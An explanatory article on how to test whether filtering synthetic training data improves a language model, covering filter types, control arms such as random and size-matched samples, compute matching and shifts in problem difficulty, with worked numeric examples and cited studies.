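# Testing whether filtering synthetic training data changes the trained model

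## What a filtering ablation is

A filtering ablation tests how removing examples from a training set affects the model trained on it. Developers now use language models to write many of the training examples for other language models, and before training they filter out some of these, typically the wrong, garbled or repetitive ones. The experiment trains one model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data, then compares their scores on the same tests. The experiment is simple, but its result is harder to interpret because filtering does more to a dataset than remove its mistakes.

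Synthetic data are training examples that a model wrote, wholly or in part. The generator is the model that writes them, the filter is the stage that keeps some and discards the rest, and the trained model is the one that learns from what remains. Each training condition in the comparison is called an arm.

Published results conflict on whether filtering helps. *S3-R1* (Goel, Udathu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to search documents for answers and concluded that verifying the synthetic questions was essential. *Open Thoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) ran more than 1,000 ablation experiments and found no answer filter that gave a significant gain. Many developers filter without rigorously testing whether it helps. The *KARL* team (2026), which built an agent that answers questions by searching documents, read through what its quality filter had flagged and thought the decisions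 justified, but ran no ablation. For *Olmo 3* (2025), one of the most fully documented open models, the Allen Institute for AI judged the effect of its filtering with what it calls a "vibe test" on a hand-made set of questions.

### From prompts to a trained model

LLM-jp, a Japanese project that builds open models, followed the usual order of steps for its latest two models, and its *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) includes counts from the process.

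The developers began with prompts, the questions and instructions that a model should learn to answer. They took these from about twenty English and Japanese sources covering dialogue, coding, science questions and safety-related requests. Some prompts were themselves synthetic. For school mathematics, people wrote 2,243 problems by hand, and a model then made 100 attempts to vary each one, with different numbers or names. About 150,000 of the results, roughly two thirds, passed the checks.

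Next, the generator, OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b, wrote the examples. For most sources it wrote both a chain of reasoning and a final answer at three settings of reasoning effort, so a single prompt could yield three examples. Other pipelines collect more answers per prompt. The Olmo 3 team, for example, collected up to 16 answers to each of many programming problems. Sampling several answers helps because the generator picks its words partly at random, so one attempt may succeed where another fails. The model trained on gpt-oss-120b's examples was a different model. Examples written by the model that trains on them are called same-model data, and using them changes what the comparison between arms means.

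LLM-jp then ran three filters in sequence. The keep rate, the share of examples that passed, varied a good deal. In one mathematics set of 50,000 prompts, between 27,040 and 35,774 examples passed, depending on the reasoning effort.

Before training, developers also decide how much of each source to use. LLM-jp capped the large sources and repeated the small ones. One slice of the mathematics data filled 1,892 blocks of 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the developers trained on 500 of them. The safety data filled 10 blocks, which they repeated 16 times. This step matters for an ablation because a cap can undo part of the filter's effect on the balance between sources.

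LLM-jp used supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further to reproduce example answers, and made two passes over about 5.4 billion tokens. This training also involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. Developers fix these choices with a number called the seed, and a different seed gives slightly different scores even when the data stay the same.

The last step is to evaluate downstream quality, which is how well the trained model does on tasks outside its training data. A single average can hide opposite effects on different tasks. When the Olmo 3 team added one set of instruction-following examples to a small base mix, the score on a test of following instructions rose from 35.7 to 70.4, while a coding score fell from 35.4 to 25.0 and a mathematics score barely moved. Whether the addition helped therefore depends on what the model is for.

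The tests must also stay out of the training data. The Olmo 3 team therefore removed any example that shared at least half of a test item's eight-word sequences, with some exceptions for stock phrases. At an earlier stage of training, the team compared matched runs with and without this kind of removal. Removal lowered scores on some benchmarks, including DROP, a reading test. The higher scores without removal may have come partly from memorization, so the declines are not an argument against the filter. On GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark that had leaked completely, the score was higher with the cleaned data.

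The process often repeats. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) depicts the whole pipeline as a loop in which the trained model may generate the data for the next round. Any effect of the filter can then carry over into that data.

### Kinds of filter

The filters that need the least compute are rules that an ordinary program can apply. LLM-jp discarded examples in which the generator had failed to separate its reasoning from its answer. The Olmo 3 rules filtered out unfinished reasoning, heavy repetition, mentions of other companies' models, and too many Chinese characters. StepFun, a Chinese developer, screened out endless repetition, harmful content and personal information for *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026). These rules catch broken examples but don't check whether a well-formed answer is right.

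A verifier checks correctness. It compares the final answer to a math problem with a known one, runs code against tests, and counts the words for an instruction such as "answer in fewer than 100 words". Verifiers are probably the most trusted kind of filter, though the answers or tests they check against can themselves be synthetic. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, QwQ-32B wrote the programs and GPT-4.1 wrote the test cases used to filter them.

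Many requests to language models have no answer key, so developers use an LLM judge, a language model that scores examples in place of a person. LLM-jp had its judge rate every response from 1 to 5 on accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality, and kept only those that scored 5 on all five. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, the same model that had written the responses. A judge can also evaluate questions. In KARL's pipeline, the judge looked at eight attempts at a question and decided whether the question was fit for training. One question asked which technology company's first chief executive was appointed by an investor instead of being one of the founders. The generator had recorded "Tesla" as the answer, but seven of the eight attempts correctly gave Apple. The judge rejected the question, whereas an answer-matching verifier would have kept it and marked those seven attempts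 wrong.

Quality classifiers are smaller models that give each text a score or a label, using far less compute than a judge. A developer might train one on samples of good and bad text. Another method, perplexity filtering, uses a language model to measure how improbable each passage is, in order to drop incoherent ones. StepFun used specialised models to find text that switched unnaturally between languages.

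Deduplication removes copies and near-copies, which may each be good examples on their own but make the dataset repetitive. Programs find them by looking for shared word sequences or similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Deduplication can remove a larger share of the data than any other filtering stage. In KARL's first round, it cut 13,882 synthetic questions to 8,358 by removing those that repeated another question's answer or were too similar to a question in the validation set.

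Some filters remove questions for reasons other than errors. After deduplication, the KARL developers had a model attempt each question eight times and dropped every question it always or never answered correctly, reasoning that neither kind teaches much. The whole pipeline kept 1,218 questions, 8.8% of the original pool. The LLM judge accounted for little of that loss, flagging 5.8% of the questions it checked. A claim that "filtering" helped or hurt KARL would therefore mean very little without specifying the stage.

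### What it means to ablate a filter

In medicine, ablation is the surgical removal of tissue, and physiologists long studied the brain by removing part of it and observing what the animal could no longer do. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) credits the computer scientist Allen Newell with bringing the word into the study of technical systems, where it means removing one component and using the change in performance to infer what that component contributed. Deep learning researchers now use the word more loosely, for almost any experiment that varies part of a system to show an improvement.

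In the stricter sense, a filtering ablation changes one thing and keeps everything else the same. Published comparisons often fall short of this. *BrowserForge* (2026), for example, recorded agents using websites, cleaned the recordings, and trained a web-browsing model on them. The model succeeded on 33.3% of test tasks with the full clean-up and 24.0% with none, and the paper concludes that verification is essential. But the clean-up combined a rule-based filter, a model that judged the recordings, and a step that rewrote the reasoning in a uniform style. With both filters but no rewriting, the model scored 31.0%, so some of the 9.3-point gap came from the rewriting, which is not filtering.

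Removing a filter from a data pipeline makes the training set larger, whereas removing most other components, such as a layer of a neural network, makes the system smaller. The model trained without the filter is trained on everything the filtered model gets, plus all the rejected examples. The two arms of the experiment therefore differ in the quantity of their data as well as its quality, which the labels "with filter" and "without filter" don't show.

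Training a model is also an expensive way to learn about a filter, which is much of the reason developers often trust filters without testing them. Van Duijn and colleagues contrast extrinsic evaluation, which trains on the data and measures the result, with intrinsic evaluation, which inspects the data directly for correctness, variety or bias. Inspection is quick and can guide decisions about single examples, while training gives no signal until a whole run is over. A filtering ablation is an extrinsic evaluation, and developers pay for it because a dataset can pass every inspection and still leave the trained model no better, or worse.

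### One pool of answers, and four changes

Suppose a generator writes 5 answers to each of 10,000 problems, for a total of 50,000 answers. Half of the problems are easy, and the generator gets 90% of its answers to them right. The other half are hard, and it gets 30% of those answers right. A perfect verifier then keeps every correct answer and discards every wrong one.

| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Whole pool |
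|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Answers written | 25,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Share of answers correct | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Answers the filter keeps | 22,500 | 7,500 | 30,000 |
| Share of the filtered set | 75% | 25% | 100% |

Filtering is meant to lower the error rate. In the unfiltered pool, 40% of the answers are wrong, and a perfect filter would remove all of them. Real filters keep some wrong answers and reject some correct ones, so the improvement is smaller.

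Filtering also reduces the amount of data, from 50,000 answers to 30,000. If both models make the same number of passes over their data, the model trained on the filtered data gets 40% less training. The reduction can be much larger, since at KARL's keep rate only about 4,400 of the 50,000 answers would remain.

Filtering also changed the mix of problems. Hard problems made up half of the pool but only a quarter of the filtered set, even though the filter did not measure difficulty and made no mistakes. It kept the correct answers, which are scarcer for hard problems. A change like this in topic, difficulty or length is called a composition shift. A similar change appears in LLM-jp's counts. At the highest reasoning effort, the filters kept 63% of the mathematics set but 95% of a large collection of Japanese language tasks. LLM-jp's caps and repetitions corrected some of the imbalance between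 sources, but they could not correct a shift towards easier problems within a source.

Filtering also changes the style of the text, sometimes deliberately. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), which compares human-written and synthetic data, removed the generator's stock opening remarks and matched the length of its texts to that of human ones. The average helpfulness answer shrank from 227 tokens to 180, and the average summary from 488 to 402. Together with the removal of near-duplicates and off-topic items, this cut about half of the raw data. A filter can change style even if it has no rule about it. If the generator's wrong answers tend to ramble, a verifier that removes them will leave shorter answers, and the trained model will learn to be brief. If the test's scorer favors short answers, the score will then rise for a reason that has little to do with correctness.

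Of these changes, fewer errors should help, less data and fewer hard problems may well hurt, and a change of style could do either. A flat score might therefore mean that the filter does nothing, or that a benefit and a harm have cancelled out. If a model trained on the 30,000 answers beats a model trained on all 50,000, the gap is the sum of all four effects, and measuring it more carefully won't separate them. Separating them takes further arms, each of which differs from the filtered set in fewer ways than the raw pool does.

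## Choosing what the filtered model is compared with

Every filtering ablation has an arm trained on the filtered data, but the conclusions it can support depend on which other arms the developer trains. Four are worth considering, and the invented pool of 50,000 answers illustrates how much they differ.

| Arm | Examples for training | Wrong answers among them | Answers to hard problems | Answers generated |
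|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered set | 30,000 | 0 | 7,500 | 50,000 |
| Everything, unfiltered | 50,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Random control | 30,000 | about 12,000 | about 15,000 | 50,000 |
| Filtered set, topped up | 50,000 | 0 | 12,500 | about 83,000 |
| Rejected examples only | 20,000 | 20,000 | 17,500 | 50,000 |

The random control consists of 30,000 answers drawn at random from the pool. For the topped-up arm, the developer keeps generating until 50,000 answers have passed the filter. At a keep rate of 60%, that takes about 83,000 generations in total (50,000 ÷ 0.6).

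### What each arm is good for

For a developer deciding whether to filter the 50,000 answers, the natural comparison is a model trained on all of them, since that is what the developer would otherwise use. This comparison shows whether filtering helps, but not why. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on recordings of agents doing synthetic command-line tasks. The model scored 12.4% on a benchmark of such tasks when trained on every recording, 6.74% when trained only on complete ones, and 5.06% when trained only on successful ones. The paper attributes the drop to the loss of more than half the data, which may well be right. But failed attempts can also contain useful commands, and a model that never sees them might do worse whatever the size of its training set. Training on random samples the same size as the filtered sets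 would have helped to separate these explanations.

The result is easier to interpret when the smaller set wins, because less data usually hurts. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) filtered a collection of software-repair tasks and trained a model on the 1,087 successful recordings that remained. That model solved 66.2% of its test tasks and beat a model trained on all 2,309 recordings. A random control would still be useful, because it would show whether any set of about 1,000 recordings beats the full 2,309 under that training recipe.

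The random control and the filtered set each have 30,000 examples from the same generator and the same prompts, so a gap between the resulting models must come from which examples the filter kept. The gap could still come from the filter's preference for easy problems (a composition shift) rather than its removal of errors.

The filtered and random arms also overlap, which limits how far apart their scores can be. At a 60% keep rate, the filter also accepted about 18,000 of the 30,000 random examples. The higher the keep rate, the larger the overlap. In one experiment in *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026), a method for finding mislabelled examples flagged 1,841 items, or 3.75% of the training set. Removing them gave a score of 0.9320 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.9325 after removing 1,841 random items and 0.9353 with the full data. The two reduced sets had about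 96% of their examples in common, so their similar scores are weak evidence about whether the flagged labels were wrong. On a different dataset, the method flagged 829 of 2,337 examples, and removing them raised the score from 0.6444 to 0.6578, the only case in the paper where filtering improved on the full data.

The topped-up arm is for a developer who can still generate more data. It has as many examples as the unfiltered pool, so the number of examples can't explain a win over that pool. But it takes about 33,000 extra generations, which the developer could have used as unfiltered data instead. A fair comparison with the same number of generations therefore needs an unfiltered arm of about 83,000 examples. Published comparisons seldom include one, and the omission matters more as the keep rate falls. At KARL's keep rate of 8.8%, refilling to 50,000 examples would take about 568,000 generations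 in total.

Topping up doesn't fix the mix of problems. As the table shows, hard problems are still only a quarter of the set. Making another three or four attempts at each of the same 10,000 problems also adds less variety than first attempts at new problems would. But if a developer writes new prompts only for the filtered arm, the two arms differ in their prompts as well as in the filtering.

Training on the rejected examples alone gives the sharpest contrast, since the two sets share no examples. It tests whether the filter's decisions are related to an example's value for training. If 20,000 rejected answers train as good a model as 20,000 accepted ones, the decisions don't matter for training, even if they are accurate about correctness. The invented pool has only 20,000 rejects, so the developer must cut the filtered set down to match. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*,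 also had too few rejects when they trained a coding agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a reward for success. They built a size-matched control mainly from tasks that their checks had rejected and filled the gap with accepted tasks. This made the two sets more alike, so the measured difference probably understates the real one.

### Passes, steps and tokens

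Two arms with different numbers of examples can't match in both passes and training steps if they use the same batch size. A pass, or epoch, is one run through the whole training set. A training step is one update of the model's weights, usually after a small batch of examples. If the batch is 32 examples and every arm makes two passes, training takes 3,125 steps on the unfiltered pool and 1,875 on the filtered set. If the developer gives both arms 3,125 steps instead, the model trained on the filtered data makes more than three passes.

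Equal passes give the smaller arm less training, and equal steps make it repeat its examples more often, so it isn't obvious which comparison is fairer. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) measured both effects on a small model that picks one option from a list, such as the department that should handle a customer's message. A language model had written all the training examples. With four passes each, 143 examples gave 12 steps and an accuracy of 74.3%, while the full 2,818 gave 160 steps and 86.9%. Khan and Misri then trained on the 143 examples for as many steps as the full set gets. Accuracy rose by only 1.9 of the 12.6 points separating the two models, which a change of seed alone could produce. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from having more distinct examples. Although accuracy didn't fall, the extra repetition raised the calibration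 error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence departs from how often it is right, from 6.7% to 20.6%.

The experiment is small and did not compare filters, but it suggests that when a filter discards most of its pool, longer training won't make up for the discarded data. It also suggests that a developer who matches the number of training steps should look at more than one measure.

Holding the number of training steps fixed instead has its own confound. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) did this within each recipe as it trained four kinds of robot controller on increasing numbers of human demonstrations, so each doubling of the data halved the number of passes over it. As the paper notes, its curves can't separate the effect on scores of adding data from the effect of the model seeing each example fewer times.

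A developer who compares the filtered set with the whole pool should ideally train the filtered arm twice, once for the same number of passes as the whole-pool arm and once for the same number of steps, and trust a conclusion that holds both times. A random control is worth including partly because it avoids this problem. With 30,000 examples in each arm, the same number of passes gives the same number of steps.

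Training sets with the same number of examples can still differ in length. *DeGMatch* (2026) counted the tokens in sets of 10,000 mathematical examples that different methods had selected from the same data. The randomly selected set had 60.3 million tokens, one method's set had 34.9 million, and the set from a method that selected by length had 142.3 million. The paper recommends reporting the number of tokens as well as the number of examples.

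The same thing can happen in the invented pool. Suppose the right answers average 400 tokens and the wrong ones, which tend to ramble, average 700. The filtered 30,000 then contain 12 million tokens and the random 30,000 about 15.6 million. To match tokens, the developer would cut the random control to about 23,000 examples, but the filtered arm would then have more examples and more steps, so no single control matches examples, steps and tokens. If the filtered arm does better with fewer tokens, the difference in tokens can't explain the improvement, and one random control is probably enough. If it does better with more tokens, the developer needs a second control matched by tokens before attributing the improvement to the filter's choice of examples.

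### OpenThoughts: a random half against seven filters

The most informative published test of answer filters is Guha and colleagues' test for the Open Thoughts project, because it includes many filters, a random control and an unfiltered arm. They ran it separately on mathematics, coding and science questions. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, wrote up to 16 answers to each question, for a total of 63,200. For each filter, they sampled 31,600 examples that passed and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. They then averaged the trained model's scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics, coding and science.

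The random control trained on 31,600 examples drawn at random from the same pool. The unfiltered arm trained on all 63,200, so it had twice as much data and roughly twice as much training. Guha and colleagues label it as not compute-controlled.

The filters used quite different criteria. In "GPT verification", GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was correct. In "majority consensus", it picked the answers that matched the most common result. Guha and colleagues also trained FastText, a small text classifier that takes little compute, to prefer text like DeepSeek-R1's to text like GPT-4o-mini's. Other filters kept the eight shortest or eight longest answers to each question, or removed answers that weren't wholly in English or that had long paragraphs. An extra filter for the code data kept only examples containing code marked as Python.

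| Arm | Math data | Code data | Science data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter (63,200 examples) | 41.9 | 42.2 | 38.3 |
| Random control | 41.6 | 39.8 | 36.5 |
| GPT verification | 40.0 | 40.7 | 35.6 |
| Majority consensus | 41.0 | 41.3 | 35.7 |
| FastText classifier | 40.7 | 42.3 | 36.8 |
| Shortest answers | 41.1 | 42.0 | 36.2 |
| Longest answers | 40.5 | 41.0 | 37.5 |
| Wholly English answers | 41.1 | 40.6 | 37.4 |
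| No long paragraphs | 38.0 | 30.3 | 35.9 |
| Marked Python code | | 41.7 | |

Most of these scores have a standard error of about half a point, so differences of a few tenths mean nothing.

On the mathematics data, no filter beat the random control. The random control came within 0.3 points of the model trained on twice the data, so the amount of data hardly mattered at this scale, and losing data can't have masked a benefit from filtering. The GPT check was among the worst filters. On the three mathematics benchmarks, the model trained on GPT-verified data scored 61.4, against 64.8 for the random control. However, GPT-4o-mini is much weaker at mathematics than DeepSeek-R1, so this result is poor evidence about filters that check against a known answer.

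The results differ on code, where halving the data at random lowered the score by 2.4 points and every filter except the one against long paragraphs beat the random control. FastText beat the control by 2.5 points and matched the unfiltered arm with half the examples. On science, all seven filters scored within a point of the random control, and the unfiltered arm scored highest.

Guha and colleagues concluded that no filter outperformed training on all the answers, and they left answer filtering out of their final pipeline. That follows from the comparison with the unfiltered arm, and it suited a project that went on to train on 1.2 million examples. But the same table supports a different decision for someone who can afford to train on only 31,600 coding examples. For that developer the relevant rival is the random control, and a good filter may be worth two points. (The best of eight filters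 will always look a little better than it is, because chance helps to pick the winner.)

It's also unclear what the winning filter selected for. The filter was a classifier that scores DeepSeek-R1's text above GPT-4o-mini's, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote every answer in the pool, so there were no answers from a weaker model to remove. The classifier's positive examples were answers to problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and half of the question sources were of other kinds, so it may have favored contest-like questions.

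The experiment could detect a useful filter, as its results for questions show. At an earlier stage, Guha and colleagues filtered the questions instead of the answers, again with a random control. For mathematics, they had GPT-4.1-mini answer each question and kept the questions that drew the longest responses. Training on these questions gave a score of 41.9, against 35.2 for random questions, a larger gain than any answer filter produced. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses instead, the same rule gave a score of 6.8. A filter's description is evidently not enough to predict its effect, and comparison with a random control reveals harm as well as gains.

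### A null result with a prediction attached

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, ran the random control late and regretted it. They were training open models to reason in Greek. Commercial models had written most of the reasoning traces, the worked steps that lead to an answer, and a verifier had already discarded the traces whose final answer was wrong. Kirouane and Petrocheilos wanted to go further and keep the traces that showed real reasoning, as opposed to those that justified a conclusion already reached. They scored each one with a formula:

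S = 0.40*b* + 0.25*v* + 0.25*p* + 0.10*ℓ*

Here *b* marks signs of backtracking, *v* marks signs that the writer checked its work, *p* is the share of the text in prose rather than numbered lists, and *ℓ* is a term for length. Backtracking has the largest weight because a tidy write-up never contains any.

Before running the test, they recorded a prediction that training on the best-scoring traces would beat training on a random sample by more than two points. They took the 15,607 of 62,562 traces with the highest structure scores (average 0.836) and drew 15,607 at random (average 0.587). The model trained on the top traces scored 69.5 on the benchmark, compared with 69.0 for the random sample and 69.5 for the full set.

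This null result is useful because the two arms did differ on the property in question. But Kirouane and Petrocheilos head their discussion "Data selection does nothing", which goes too far. Changing only the seed moved their benchmark score by up to 7.7 points, so single runs couldn't have confirmed a two-point gain. The verifier had also already run in all three arms, so the experiment tests whether a style filter adds anything to a correctness filter. It doesn't test whether the correctness filter was worth having.

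Smaller, more selective sets of the Greek data no longer appeared to train better models when both samples came from one pool. The earlier results compared sets from different versions of the data, so they couldn't separate the effect of a set's size from that of its origin.

### Why random selection is hard to beat

Diddee and Ippolito (2024) had already found much the same with instruction data, meaning requests and model responses. In *Chasing Random*, they tested four well-known selection methods in more than 60 configurations, varying the source dataset and the number of examples selected. They trained LLaMA-7B and evaluated each resulting model on four benchmarks. One method had GPT-3.5 grade every response from 1 to 5, much as LLM judges do now, and another took the longest responses. None of the four consistently beat random selection across the benchmarks.

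The rankings also changed with the number of examples selected and the test used. On Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 examples, the Cherry method did best when Diddee and Ippolito selected 5,000 examples and worst when they selected 10,000. A developer who compared methods at the smaller size would have picked the wrong one for the larger. Random selection came last on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but was competitive on an average of several tasks.

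To limit overlap, Diddee and Ippolito redrew any random sample that shared more than 30% of its examples with a method's selection, except on Dolly, which was too small for that. They also built a "strict random" arm from examples that none of the methods had ranked among its best 10,000. This is close to the rejected-only arm, but it excludes what any of several filters would have kept.

Fine-tuning on all of Dolly cost $5.20 in rented computing. Selecting the data cost about $32 with Cherry, about $10 with DEITA, $3.70 with GPT-3.5 grading, and almost nothing when picking the longest responses. A filter saves money only if it costs less than the training it avoids, and on small datasets it often doesn't. These models and prices are old, but the cost of selection still matters, especially for filters that call a large judge model for every example.

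In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) offer an explanation for why random selection is a strong baseline. They tested five scores that favor difficult examples, on three question-answering datasets and two open models, and found random selection competitive throughout and often best. They then grouped each dataset into clusters of similar examples and measured how much each selected subset's distribution across the clusters differed from the full dataset's. Random subsets always differed least. Models tended to do worse the more their training subset differed from the full dataset, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. They argue that random selection does well because it covers everything in the data, and that methods lose this coverage when they favor one kind of example.

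The evidence for this is a correlation, as Pandia and colleagues acknowledge. They then ran a more direct test, selecting one example from each cluster and ignoring difficulty. On the three question-answering datasets, this only matched random selection, as expected if random samples already cover the data well. On 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a much more varied training mixture, they compared the two methods on three benchmarks at five selection sizes. The cluster method beat random selection in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one, and lost in three, including a loss of 4.7 points on a coding test. So the paper's statement that its method outperforms all the others on the varied mixture is true only as a tendency.

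The random control is therefore hard to beat in a filtering ablation. It keeps the breadth of the pool, so a filter that narrows the data does better only if its better examples help more than the lost breadth hurts.

Random selection sometimes does clearly worse than targeted selection. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) used samples from the target tasks to decide which training examples to keep, and its method, RDS+, beat a balanced random selection. The gap was largest when the method kept a small part of the pool. RDS+ also selected 939,000 examples from the data behind Tülu 3, as many as the official training mix, and the resulting model beat the official one. The difficulty scores and quality grades in the other studies were not based on target tasks in this way. Correctness filters are an intermediate case. They select for a definite property, but the ablation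 has to test whether that property matters to the trained model.

### Two comparisons that leave the filter's effect unclear

S3-R1 bases its claim that verification is essential on an arm called "Hard Unverified". Goel and colleagues began with 10,000 questions that were hard for their model and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new questions from the same source documents. Their filter had Gemini answer each new question twice, once from the right documents and once from 40 documents that a simple keyword search returned. A question passed if the two answers were similar enough. The unverified arm skipped this filter, and its model performed worse than the one trained on verified questions.

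The verified and unverified arms probably trained for the same number of steps, since Goel and colleagues list 600 for their runs. But the amount and mix of data may have differed. The paper reports neither the size of the synthetic pools nor the keep rate, and it presents the results of this ablation only as curves. Training drew questions from the original and synthetic sets combined, so a larger synthetic pool would also make up a larger share of the training. For example, if there were 20,000 original questions and 10,000 synthetic ones, and half of the synthetic ones passed the filter, the synthetic share would be 20% with the filter and 33% without it.

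This matters because, in the same study, Goel and colleagues found that a model trained on verified synthetic questions alone made no learning progress. A higher share of synthetic questions could therefore hurt even if every one of them were sound. The verification step may be as valuable as the paper concludes, since a question without a findable answer wastes an attempt and a wrong reference answer rewards mistakes. But the experiment can't separate that benefit from the effect of changing the mixture. Using a random sample of the unverified questions, the same size as the verified set, would have kept the mixture constant without requiring more training.

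In *When Does Synthetic Pose Data Help?*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a weaker comparison and acknowledged this. They trained a model to locate people's joints in photographs, using 1,589 real images with or without synthetic ones, and tested it on 280 real images. On a standard accuracy measure, the model scored 0.746 out of 1 when trained on the real images alone, 0.761 with 479 unfiltered synthetic images added, and 0.753 with 518 filtered ones added.

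The filtered and unfiltered sets came from separate generation runs, and the filtered set is larger. The arms therefore differ in the number of images and in random variation between runs, as well as in filtering. Shen and colleagues say that their comparison confounds selection quality with pool size, and they draw no conclusion about the filter. They also cannot be sure that synthetic images helped at all, because each condition had a single run and the arms with synthetic images got more updates over the same maximum of 100 passes.

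The test that Shen and colleagues describe for images is also a good one for text. The developer freezes one parent pool and draws sets of equal size from it: one at random, one using each stage of the filter alone, and one using all the stages together. The developer also trains a model on real data only, repeating the images until it has had as many updates as the others, to find out what the synthetic data add. Shen and colleagues ask for three to five seeds per condition.

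### Reading the arms together

The patterns below assume that the differences are larger than chance would produce, and that "ties" means the arms perform equally, not that the test is too noisy to separate them. The random control is always the same size as the filtered set.

| Pattern across the arms | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Filtered beats both the random control and the full pool | The filter helps at this data size, and the rejected examples did more harm than their volume was worth. |
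| Filtered beats the random control and ties with the full pool | The filter picks better than chance. It saves training compute without raising the score. |
| Filtered beats the random control but loses to the full pool | The filter picks better than chance, but the pool is too small to discard so much. A topped-up arm is the next thing to try. |
| Filtered ties with the random control, and both lose to the full pool | The loss of data explains the drop. The filter picks no better than chance. |
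| Filtered ties with the random control, and both beat the full pool | Less data or fewer steps helped, and the filter's choices didn't matter. |
| All three tie | Neither volume nor selection matters much here, or the arms overlap too much to differ. |
| Filtered loses to the random control | The filter removes useful examples or narrows the mix. |
| Filtered beats the random control at equal examples but ties at equal tokens | The gain came from the amount of text. |
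| Rejected examples do as well as accepted ones at equal size | The filter's criterion is irrelevant to training value, even if its verdicts are accurate. |
| Topped-up set beats the full pool of 50,000 but not an unfiltered 83,000 | Extra generation helps, but the developer gains nothing by filtering what it produces. |
| Topped-up set beats an unfiltered 83,000 | At this keep rate, the filter is worth what it throws away. |

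## Separating better answers from a different mix of problems

A random control has the same size as the filtered set but keeps the pool's mix of problems, so a gap between the two models can come from better answers or from the changed mix. In the invented pool, filtering with the perfect verifier cuts the share of answers to hard problems from 50% to 25%, while the random control keeps it at about 50%. The filtered set also has 12,000 fewer wrong answers than the control. If the filtered model scores one point higher, the filter may have had almost no effect, or the correct answers may have added four points while the loss of hard problems took away three. In the second case, the developer should keep the filter and restore the original mix.

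The size of the shift depends on how unevenly the filter treats the two groups. If a share *h* of the pool is hard, and the filter passes a share *p* of the hard answers and a share *q* of the easy ones, the hard share after filtering is

*hp* / (*hp* + (1 − *h*)*q*)

With *h* = 0.5, *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.9, filtering lowers the hard share to 25%. With a stronger generator that got 80% of the hard answers and 98% of the easy ones right, the share would fall only to 45%. The shift is largest when many problems are near the limit of what the generator can do, and these are often the problems developers want most.

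### Ways to hold the mix still

The simplest fix is to keep the same number of correct answers for every problem. In the invented pool, each problem has five answers, and each answer has an independent 90% chance of being correct if the problem is easy and 30% if it is hard. The table shows what happens when the developer limits how many correct answers to keep per problem.

| Correct answers kept per problem | Easy answers | Hard answers | Total | Hard share |
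|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 | 5,000 | 4,160 | 9,160 | 45% |
| At most 2 | 9,998 | 6,519 | 16,517 | 39% |
| At most 3 | 14,955 | 7,334 | 22,289 | 33% |
| No limit | 22,500 | 7,500 | 30,000 | 25% |

A limit of one correct answer per problem nearly restores the balance, but it discards more than two thirds of the correct answers. It also can't bring back the roughly 840 hard problems for which all five attempts failed. Real pools probably lose more problems, since they include some that the generator never solves.

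A developer can generate more answers to hard problems instead of discarding answers to easy ones. An easy problem in the invented pool has 4.5 correct answers on average, and matching that for the hard problems would take 15 attempts at each, or 50,000 extra generations. Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) took a step in this direction in *OpenCodeReasoning*. After noticing that DeepSeek-R1 had solved easy and medium programming problems far more often than hard ones, they had it write several more solutions to each of about 4,500 hard questions.

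More attempts at hard problems can also add errors, because real verifiers accept some wrong answers. If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers, about 1% of the easy answers it keeps are wrong (250 of 22,750), compared with 19% of the hard ones (1,750 of 9,250). Restoring the hard share to 50% would then raise the error rate of the whole set from about 6% to 10%.

How much a limit on answers per problem harms the trained model depends on how useful a second or third answer to the same problem is. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coder*, tested this with their X-Coder models, trained on synthetic programming-contest tasks. They compared three sets of 64,000 solutions: one solution to each of 64,000 tasks, four to each of 16,000, and eight to each of 8,000. The more tasks a set covered, the better the model trained on it. This suggests that filtering out an extra answer does less damage than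 filtering out a problem altogether.

Extra answers help when the set of problems is fixed. In *OpenMMReasoner*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reason about images. When they raised the number of verified answers per question from one to eight, the average score on three benchmarks rose from 50.5 to 55.2. The training set also grew from about 59,000 examples to 583,000, so some of the gain may come simply from more data.

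Another option is to leave the filtered set alone and build a second control with the same mix of problems. In the invented pool, this means randomly drawing 22,500 answers to easy problems and 7,500 answers to hard ones, whether or not they are correct.

| Arm | Easy answers | Hard answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered set | 22,500 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Control matched on size and difficulty | 22,500 | 7,500 | about 7,500 |
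| Random control, matched on size only | about 15,000 | about 15,000 | about 12,000 |

The gap between the filtered set and the difficulty-matched control estimates the value of correct answers for this mix of problems. The gap between the difficulty-matched control and the ordinary random control estimates the effect of changing the mix, which includes the lower error rate on easy problems. The two gaps add up to the gap between the filtered set and the random control.

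This method is called stratifying because the developer divides the data into strata (here easy and hard) and fixes the number drawn from each. It needs a trusted measure of difficulty. With only two strata, the filter can still shift the mix within each one, because the easier hard problems pass more often than the hardest. The matched control also shares about three quarters of its examples with the filtered set, which makes any effect of filtering harder to detect.

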